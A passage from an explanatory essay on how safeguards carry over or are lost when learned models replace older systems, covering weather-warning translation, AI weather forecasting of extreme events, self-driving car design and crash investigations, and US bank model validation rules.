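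The service built a different check for them, described in *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026). A second model, without weather training, translates every text back into English, and software compares the result with the original. If a Spanish warning omitted the mention of hail, the back-translation should omit it too.

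The comparison is imprecise, however. In one example, the Spanish translation of "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the human translation and the French was not, yet the Spanish scored lower on COMET, a measure of similarity in meaning (0.72 against 0.94 out of 1). Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues use this example to illustrate how the measures behave, and some of the measures work less well on very short phrases. The scores also go to a dashboard that shows staff which products and languages need more training, but a warning may have reached the public before anyone acts on its low score.

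Readers get a notice that the translation may contain errors and omissions, and that the English text is the authorised version. They can also give each translation a thumbs up or down. Both safeguards depend on readers noticing mistakes, and the people who most need the translation are the least able to compare it with the English.

The move to Lilt also removed manual translation as a fallback. The contract, worth nearly $6 million over five years with a renewal option each spring (Miami New Times, 2025), lapsed at the start of April 2025. O'Malley (2025), in *National Weather Service no longer translating products*, reported that the service had stopped providing translations, and that it had replaced manual translation in late 2023 because it was too labour-intensive to sustain. Translations were due to resume on 28 April, after a month in which flash floods hit parts of Louisiana, according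 to Grist. By 2026, 31 offices were issuing warnings in up to 12 languages. Forecasters could not have matched that by hand, so another lapse would affect more people.

Canada is considering full automation too. In January 2026 its environment department, now called Environment and Climate Change Canada (ECCC), published *Demonstration of a Generative AI Translation Tool Specialized in Meteorological Jargon*, a request for information about tools that translate "WITHOUT human intervention". The request did not offer a contract. Western Standard reported that the weather service did not disclose how many translators it employs or how much it might save.

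The American notice would be hard to use in Canada because federal institutions there must publish in English and French at the same time and in equal quality, whether a person or a machine does the translating. The 2024 request also asked suppliers how their systems would pick out suspicious texts for validation, which could restore something like METEO's rejections. But a translator would have to be on duty to handle rejected sentences, and the cost of round-the-clock staffing is one reason the service looked for a fully automated system.

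## Weather forecasting: physical models and learned models

Weather services now use machine learning to produce forecasts as well as to translate warnings. For decades, forecasts came from simulations of the atmosphere, and the physics in those simulations was a safeguard. Newer models learn from past weather instead. They are still specialist models, but they use the kind of general method that Sutton described.

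### How a physical model works

A physical model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each one. It calculates how fast each quantity is changing, moves forward a few minutes and repeats:

next state = current state + rate of change × time step

The rates come from physical laws. Pressure differences accelerate the air, air that leaves one box must enter another, and rain removes water from the air above. Computers solve the equations for these laws only approximately, and scientists tune simplified formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud.

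The simulation also needs a starting point, which is an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere called the *analysis*. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

The laws rule out many impossible forecasts. In a tropical cyclone, for example, the wind has to fit the pressure. Above the lowest layer of air, the two roughly satisfy

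g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed and f reflects the Earth's rotation. A steeper pressure drop towards the centre makes the left side of the equation larger, so the wind must be stronger. A physical model is therefore unlikely to forecast a very deep cyclone with gentle winds.

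The same equations apply to weather that nobody has observed. They don't limit forecast temperatures to the existing record, although a forecast of a record heatwave can still be wrong.

Because the analysis of current conditions is never exact, ECMWF also runs an *ensemble* of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 15 of 50 runs predict temperatures above 40 °C in a city, the forecast probability is 30%. The ensemble method is external to the model, so it can be kept when the model changes more easily than a conservation law, which is built into a physical model's equations.

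### What learned models changed

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) are neural networks trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. Each takes in the recent state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its own prediction as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. GraphCast has no equation that enforces conservation of air or energy, and whatever it has learned about physics comes from the data.

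ECMWF put its learned model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025. Its announcement, reposted by the blog GeoGarage (2025), said that AIFS would run "side by side" with the physical model and use about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. ECMWF added an ensemble version on 1 July 2025, rebuilding the ensemble safeguard for the learned model.

AIFS usually forecasts better than the physical model. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that its errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% smaller. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to an extra half-day to a day of notice. AIFS also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it made them too weak, and its intensity errors were generally larger than the physical model's.

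Losing the physical laws caused visible errors. After a change to the soil moisture in its starting data, AIFS produced blobs of rain far from any weather system, which its developers called "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) found that the network had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain. Rain makes soil wet, but the network was apparently also predicting rain from wet soil, much as the pneumonia models had predicted lower risk from asthma. ECMWF corrected the starting data and retrained the network to give soil moisture less weight. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding some physical constraints substantially improved its rain forecasts, so ECMWF has rebuilt part of this safeguard too.

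The starting data still come from the physical model, so an improvement there can harm the learned one. In May 2026 ECMWF gave the physical model a better representation of sea ice and the ocean. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, found that the new analysis made the existing AIFS worse. They retrained it with five months of trial data from the new system mixed into the older data. The retrained version coped better, but some of its Arctic temperature errors were 30% larger than before when measured against the analysis. The deterioration was less evident when measured against observations.

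### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a learned model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They used data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train.

For one version, the team removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the top three categories, and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples but kept all the strong cyclones, so they could tell whether the missing storms or the smaller dataset made the difference. For two other versions, they removed strong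 cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. A fifth version used all the data. They trained each version five times from different random starts, which made 25 models.

The test covered 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. In these data, Category 5 means a pressure below 970 hPa. Each of a version's five copies forecast every storm from 51 starting points, giving 5,100 forecasts per version.

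The full version and the control forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, it forecast that the storm would weaken and then slowly recover. When started from a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, it again forecast weakening. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

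It scored about as well as the other versions on ordinary weather, both globally and in the tropics. It also forecast the paths of the strong cyclones about as well. A centre that looked only at average scores could have approved it.

The lack of strong cyclones in the training data probably mattered more than missing physics. The full version, which was trained on strong cyclones, forecast them much better, even though it broke the balance between wind and pressure near the storm's centre about as badly. Examples from another ocean also helped, since versions trained without strong cyclones from one ocean still forecast many of them there.

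Learning from heavier storms in other places also helped GraphCast forecast a real disaster. In April 2024, Dubai had about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. When the team retrained GraphCast on data in which similar storms elsewhere never exceeded 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. A learned model may therefore be able to predict weather that is new to one city, but a storm stronger than any of its kind on Earth is much harder to forecast.

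### A lower average error and a missed heatwave

An average can hide such a failure. In an invented example, a city has 99 days at 30 °C and one at 43 °C. Its old record was 38 °C, and it issues a heat warning when the forecast is above 40 °C.

The physical model is wrong by 2 °C every day and forecasts 41 °C for the hot day. The learned model is wrong by 1 °C on ordinary days but forecasts 38 °C for the hot day. Its average error is (99 × 1 + 5)/100 = 1.04 °C, about half that of the physical model, but a city relying on it gets no warning of the hot day.

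Forecasts of an extreme event are better scored on all days, including those when the event didn't happen. If only the extreme days counted, a model that forecast 43 °C every day would look accurate. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. The *Brier score* avoids it by averaging (p − o)² over all days, where p is the forecast probability of the event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

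| | Physical model | Learned model | "43 °C every day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.00 °C | 1.04 °C | 12.87 °C |
| Error on the hot day | 2 °C | 5 °C | 0 °C |
| Brier score for "above 40 °C" | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model that never forecast extreme heat would match the learned model's seemingly excellent score of 0.01. Forecasters therefore usually report how much a model's score improves on that of a reference model.

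*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) covers tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather, a Chinese learned model, forecast their paths better than physical models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, a study that first appeared as a preprint in 2025, looked for the same problem worldwide. For every land location outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. (One heatwave can produce many of these cases, because neighbouring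 locations count separately.)

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. Over all days, the learned models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate almost everywhere, with the biggest gap in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

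They checked for the forecaster's dilemma, for example by counting false alarms and by selecting cases based on the forecasts instead of the outcomes. HRES still performed better.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair for another reason. Developers train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of all possible outcomes. If there is a 90% chance of 35 °C and a 10% chance of 45 °C, the model will forecast the average, 36 °C, even if it has learned that 45 °C is possible. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 45 °C.

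Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles on forecasts of record heat in 2022. They tested two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physical ensemble. They also tested the physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services use.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every run |
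|---|---|---|
| Physical | (reference) | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than any run of the physical ensemble had predicted, even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have the same trouble with records, because they learn from the same history. This result is strong evidence against that expectation for heat, but it covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that learned models have trouble going beyond their training data. The result also doesn't show that single-forecast models can predict records. A city that issues warnings based on GraphCast's single forecast would still miss records, whatever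 the reason the forecast is too low.

Cyclone winds remain harder to forecast than cyclone positions. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested the type of model behind WeatherNext 2 on cyclones from 2025 in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). The model gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than the physical ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, but it still underestimated peak winds.

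One cause is that the training data's grid is too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model also trained on a database of nearly 5,000 cyclones, which experts had compiled from observations. Its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble. It also forecast wind speed better than HAFS, the specialised US hurricane model. The model still needed experts' knowledge, but got it from training data instead of equations.

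### Why verification carried over

*Verification* is the routine comparison of forecasts with the weather that followed. It needs only the forecast and the outcome, so forecasting centres could keep it when neural networks arrived. ECMWF's 2025 evaluation report lists scores for AIFS and other learned models alongside those for the physical model.

Weather is unusually well suited to this safeguard because the outcome is known within days and the forecast doesn't change it. In the pneumonia records, by contrast, treatment had changed who died, so a dangerous prediction could score well.

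Developers can also build up a record for a new model before anyone relies on it by running it on past years that it didn't train on. Alet and colleagues fixed their design, then tested it on cyclones from 2023 to 2025, retraining the model before each year only on earlier data. Such tests make it much less of a problem that the count of test cases restarts with each new model, except for rare events. Even a model that caught all 20 Category 5 cyclones in Sun and colleagues' test could have a true miss rate of up to 14%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

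Scoring a forecast still requires deciding what counts as the actual weather. Wessel and colleagues compared two ECMWF reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When forecasts were scored against the second reconstruction, the physical ensemble sometimes beat the learned ones on records. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again did better, by 7% to 19% in the Brier score for records. Reconstructions cover the whole globe, but they come from a physical model and can inflate the scores of forecasts with similar biases, so a centre that changes models also needs to check forecasts against instrument measurements.

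### Why centres run both kinds of model

ECMWF still runs both a physical model and a learned model, AIFS, and upgraded both on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). It removed some duplication by ending its real-time runs of other organisations' learned models and merging its high-resolution forecast, HRES, into the physical ensemble.

One reason to keep the physical model is that AIFS starts its forecasts from the physical model's analysis. Another is protection against unprecedented weather, which is why Zhang and colleagues call it "vital" to fund both kinds of model. Wessel and colleagues' results weaken the second reason in the case of heat, but nobody has shown the same for every kind of extreme.

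The two kinds of model also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them helps. The US National Hurricane Center averages several models as a guide for its forecasters, who began using Alet and colleagues' model in 2025. In tests on past storms, adding it to a weighted average reduced position errors by 28% on average and wind speed errors by 6%. The existing average predicted wind speed several days ahead better than the new model alone, so the older models were still useful.

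Running a physical model and a learned model together protects less than running two fully independent systems would. An error in the analysis they share can make both forecasts wrong, and when the forecasts differ, a forecaster has to decide which to believe. Adding more learned models may not help much, because the ones Zhang and colleagues tested tended to go wrong on the same records.

Learned models may not always depend on the physical analysis. In November 2026 ECMWF announced real-time trials of a system that forecasts directly from observations. If that system becomes good enough, the physical model will be worth funding only if it helps catch the new system's mistakes.

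## Self-driving cars: hand-written driving rules and end-to-end networks

Some carmakers also run an older system of hand-written rules alongside a learned one, while others have removed most of the older system. When the two systems disagree in a moving car, software has to settle the disagreement in a fraction of a second, whereas a forecaster can take time to compare two forecasts.

### From separate modules to one network

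*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older design, which splits driving into steps. A perception module uses cameras and other sensors to work out what is around the car, where each object is and how fast it is moving. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

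*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on learned driving, points out that people wrote the planning rules in this design by hand. If engineers wanted the car to stop at stop signs, they wrote a rule that colleagues could read, test and change. When a car braked for no reason, engineers could check whether the perception system had reported an object that wasn't there or the planner had reacted badly to a correct report. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) says that such systems behave predictably within their established capabilities.

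The handovers between modules are a weak point. Perception commonly reduces each moving object to a box and discards the other details. In the survey's example, before a car can react sensibly to a ball in the road, engineers have to add balls to the objects that perception detects. Someone then has to write a planning rule, perhaps to slow down in case a child runs after the ball. The designers have to foresee every such case. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the usual scores for detecting objects can have little to do with good planning, so designers may also improve the wrong thing.

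*End-to-end driving* treats everything from sensor data to driving commands as one learning task. One design in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) takes a camera image, other measurements and a high-level command, and directly outputs an action. Developers train such networks mainly through *imitation learning* or *reinforcement learning*. In imitation learning, the network copies recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and gets rewards for good results. If drivers in the recordings slowed down for balls, the network can learn to do the same even if no one listed balls as a category.

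End-to-end networks can still have internal parts. Some networks also learn to detect objects or estimate depth, and engineers can inspect those outputs. But engineers train the parts together to produce good driving, and no readable rule connects a detected stop sign to the brakes.

### What Tesla removed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver supervises. Customers began receiving version 12 in early 2024. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes the release notes, which said that a single network trained on "millions of video clips" had replaced over 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Fortune (2025) reported that the rest of the system kept its hand-written commands until the end of September 2024.

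Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had shown an early version in a live demonstration. According to InsideEVs, Musk said that version 11 had code for roundabouts and that version 12 had "basically none" of the old code. The car handled a roundabout well, but at one stop sign it slowed without stopping and drove over the line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driving software, said only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop.

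A network that copies human drivers will learn to roll through stop signs unless its developers prevent it. Tesla's older software also did this, because programmers had written a function for it. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the function with a software update. To remove the same habit from a network, developers have to change its training examples or rewards, retrain it, and then test whether the habit has gone and whether the retraining has damaged anything else.

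It is hard to tell from public figures whether the network drove better than the code. Fortune cited data that Tesla owners collected on how far their cars went between critical driver interventions. The average in city driving rose from 21 miles to 40 with a later update, but both versions already used a network in cities, so the figures can't measure the effect of removing the code.

### Large vision-language models

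A network trained only on driving is still a specialist model. Some developers have started to use *vision-language-action models*, which have the image and language abilities of general models and also output driving actions. In 2024, for example, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published a research model called EMMA, built on Google's Gemini.

Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, it takes in video and writes out its reasoning, and Nvidia intends it for rare or novel situations. Sources differ on whether Alpamayo itself runs in cars. Nvidia's product page describes it as part of the car's end-to-end system, while Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes it as a large "teacher" model that developers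 use to make smaller models for the car. Both could be true if the cars run a smaller version under the same name.

Alpamayo's written reasoning gives weaker assurance than MYCIN's WHY command, which displayed the rule in use. The model generates its explanation as another output, and a plausible explanation can be wrong about what caused the car to turn.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A safeguard can also be a set of limits on what the car does, however it decides to do it. In 2017 three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver assistance systems, proposed such limits under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model states five rules of careful driving in mathematical form:

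- Don't hit a car from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't assume that others will give you the right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted a mathematical model because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They put a human driver's risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident, so even that distance would not be enough evidence. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 90 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver.

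Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, which multiplies the required test distance by a thousand. After any change to the planning software, the testing would have to start again. Simulation doesn't remove the need for this driving, because a simulator that predicts accidents correctly for one planner may be wrong for another. For example, it may not include how human drivers react when a new planner confuses them.

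The rule against hitting a car from behind sets a minimum following distance:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The last column gives values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe gap between the two cars | to be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
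| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Most the rear car may accelerate during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | Least the rear car will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Most the front car is assumed to brake | 8 m/s² |

The formula assumes the worst case that these values allow. The front car brakes as hard as it can at the moment when the rear car starts to accelerate. During the one-second response time, the rear car travels 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 m and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs 23²/8, or about 66.1 m, to stop. The front car stops within 20²/16 = 25 m. The gap has to cover the difference:

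21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 m, or about 63 m

That is a gap of just over three seconds, longer than the two seconds that many driving instructors teach. The required gap depends heavily on the values chosen. It falls to 43 m if the rear car responds in half a second, and rises to 88 m if the front car could stop instantly. A car that always kept 88 m gaps would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these determine what one driver may assume about another.

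When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car may keep accelerating at up to *a* for no longer than the response time. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for this direction of travel with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and extends the guarantee to executable code.

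None of this depends on how the car chooses its path, so a company could use the same limits to check a planner with 300,000 lines of code, an end-to-end network or a model built on Gemini. The company would not need a new proof after retraining a network.

### What happens when perception is wrong

The proof assumes accurate values for the speeds and the gap, which the car gets from perception. Suppose the front car in the example is travelling at 15 m/s but perception reports 20 m/s. The checker will accept a gap of 63 m, although the formula requires 74 m at the true speed. If perception misses the front car, the checker cannot check the gap to it.

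This objection is especially strong when the checker uses the planner's own perception, because a single perception error can then cause mistakes in both. An end-to-end network may not produce a list of objects and speeds for the checker to use. If it doesn't, the company has to add separate perception software, which keeps part of the old design.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that perception is easier to test than planning. Engineers can test perception on recordings by comparing its output with what was there. They can't fully test a planner that way, because other drivers react to what the car does. The researchers also propose at least two independent sensing systems, each of which can detect any given object.

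A simplified calculation shows why two systems help so much. The target is one fatal error in a billion hours. If two systems fail independently, and an accident requires both to fail in the same hour, each can fail about once in 32,000 hours, because (1/32,000)² is about one in a billion. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours of recordings without a failure would establish that rate for each system. This is close to the Mobileye team's estimate of roughly 100,000 hours, and far below the billions that test driving would require.

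Most of the saving comes from assuming that the two systems fail independently. If one in a hundred of the first system's failures has a cause that also disables the second, such as heavy rain, both will fail together about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times the target rate. A camera and a radar are less likely than two cameras to fail for the same reason, but their makers still have to measure how often they fail together. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, also cites an extension called PURSS that accounts for uncertain perception.

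### Two systems in one car

Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz kept a rule-based layer. Nvidia announced that in the new Mercedes CLA, an end-to-end system does the main driving while a "classical safety stack" (a *stack* is a full set of driving software) runs in parallel. The driver still has to supervise. According to Nvidia's product page, the second stack has its own planning and its own safety-certified perception, which partly answers the objection about shared perception. The page doesn't establish how independent the two stacks are, and a blocked camera could affect both if they share it.

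In *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, the software company Spyrosoft explains how the classical, rule-based stack and the end-to-end network work together. Each proposes a path, and an arbiter picks the safer and more comfortable one. A mathematical rule called the Safety Force Field sets a limit that neither may cross. Engineers can analyse and document the classical stack under existing car safety standards, while the network handles situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

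The classical stack protects best against hazards that its designers foresaw. If its perception doesn't recognise a ball, it won't stop the network from driving on. It can also block a sensible manoeuvre or brake unnecessarily. Loosening its limits to avoid such interruptions also weakens the protection, much as lowering b_max does in Mobileye's formula.

Waymo has described a design between the two. Its learned models also produce an explicit description of nearby objects and the road, so other software in the car can check a planned path against it. The design keeps the kind of intermediate result that engineers inspected in the older one, although a network now does much more of the driving.

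Tesla depends more heavily on the person in the driver's seat. That safeguard survived the change from hand-written code to a neural network, but it works only if the driver notices an error in time. This may become harder as errors become rarer, because drivers who seldom need to intervene may pay less attention.

### Crash reports and US investigations

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. It has several inquiries into Tesla's system.

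| Concern | Vehicles | Reports behind the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in fog, glare and other poor visibility | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, one of them fatal |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | 2.88 million | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | about 1,000 | A petition, which NHTSA was reviewing in October 2026 |

The first inquiry began in October 2024. NHTSA has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that, according to the agency, FSD failed to warn drivers when common conditions blinded its cameras, and that Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes. Without a warning, drivers may not know that the cameras are blinded, which undermines the human safeguard.

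The second inquiry, opened in October 2025, covers errors that the older design addressed with explicit rules. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, mentions running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. In six of the reported crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The third row comes from Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

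Reports of deaths continued through 2026. In June a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver was reportedly using a driver assistance system. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) put the number of special NHTSA investigations into crashes of this kind, all involving Teslas, at nearly 50 since 2016. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, described a death in New Jersey in which Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. In November Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal records, parts of which are redacted. (Autopilot is Tesla's simpler assistance system.)

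These reports can't show whether Tesla's network is more dangerous than its old code. "Engaged" doesn't mean the software caused the crash. The counts also combine Autopilot with FSD, and some include crashes from long before the 2024 change. Comparing the two designs would require complete crash reports and the miles driven with each design on similar roads.

Waymo's record allows a better comparison with human drivers. In a 2025 study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. This is good evidence about Waymo's finished product, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from its checks. Waymo's use of lidar and radar as well as cameras, and its choice of where the cars operate, may also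 contribute.

### UN rules that leave the design open

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two texts with the same technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ. UN Regulation 185 is binding in places that apply it, such as the European Union and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

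Neither text requires manufacturers to use hand-written rules or a separate checker. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation requires no particular technology and sets no numerical performance limits. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated driving safety, called the adopted rules "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

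The central requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer must define where and in what conditions the car may drive itself, identify the hazards and show how it has dealt with them. The car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests on roads, on tracks and in simulators, a data recorder in each vehicle, and monitoring after sale.

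A company that replaces its planner with a network must still meet the same requirements, but it may have to produce much of the evidence again. If the system includes an independent checker, the company can keep using a proof about following distances in its safety case after retraining the network. Without a checker, it has to rely more on test results, which lose some of their value with each retraining.

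Without numerical limits, assessors must use a lot of judgment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes the rules easier to apply to future designs, but two authorities may accept different evidence for the same car. For example, the draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but assessors still need a way to decide which car caused one. RSS gives a precise answer in some cases, though the rules don't require manufacturers to use it. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

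The binding rules had no effect on the supervised FSD that Tesla's customers use. They cover systems at Level 3 and above, which do all the driving within set conditions. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when asked. FSD (Supervised) is Level 2, so the driver must watch the road at all times. The United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving in May 2026, and Sidley's lawyers thought it would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. For the roughly three million Teslas under investigation, the main federal safeguard is still NHTSA's power to order a recall over a safety defect, which applies whether the defect is in a line of code or in a network.

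## Banks: model validation rules and generative AI

Like the power to recall cars, US lending law applies regardless of the technology used, so it covers a refused loan whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision. From 2011, US bank regulators also expected banks to follow a detailed procedure for validating their models. In April 2026 they replaced that procedure, and the replacement does not cover *generative AI* (systems that produce text, images or code), which includes general models.

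### From loan officers to credit scores

Banks had already been through one such replacement. Loan officers once relied on experience to decide who got credit. In the late 1950s, large stores and finance companies began using *credit scoring*, in which a statistical formula turns facts about an applicant into a number. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers were using it by the end of the 1970s.

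Loan officers often worked through a list of requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and might reject an applicant at the first failure without looking further. A credit score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. It also gives identical applications the same result, whereas two loan officers might disagree. Scoring a few million applications costs little more than scoring a few hundred.

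To build the formula, a lender collects records of past loans, traditionally including at least 1,500 that went bad. Statisticians then look for the facts that best distinguish the bad loans from the repaid ones.

The change also removed a check on errors, because a loan officer who reads a file may notice a mistake in the applicant's credit record, while a formula uses the wrong figure. Lenders kept human judgement for multimillion-dollar loans to large businesses, because these are too few and too different from one another for a standard formula.

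### What the law requires of scores and refusals

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the detailed rules, called Regulation B, from the Federal Reserve and reissued them as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). In its official commentary, the CFPB (2014) confirmed that the Act and the rules cover every method of judging applicants, whether by people or by score.

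As the Federal Reserve (2010) explained to Congress, Regulation B bars credit scoring systems from using race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It requires a system to be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" only if the system uses age. To meet that test, a lender has to build the system from data on good and bad borrowers, validate it with accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it from time to time.

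According to BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, an automated system that fails Reg B's test is still legal, but counts as "judgmental", like a loan officer. A bank could therefore let a general model assess applications without validating it under this rule, as long as the model didn't use age as a predictor.

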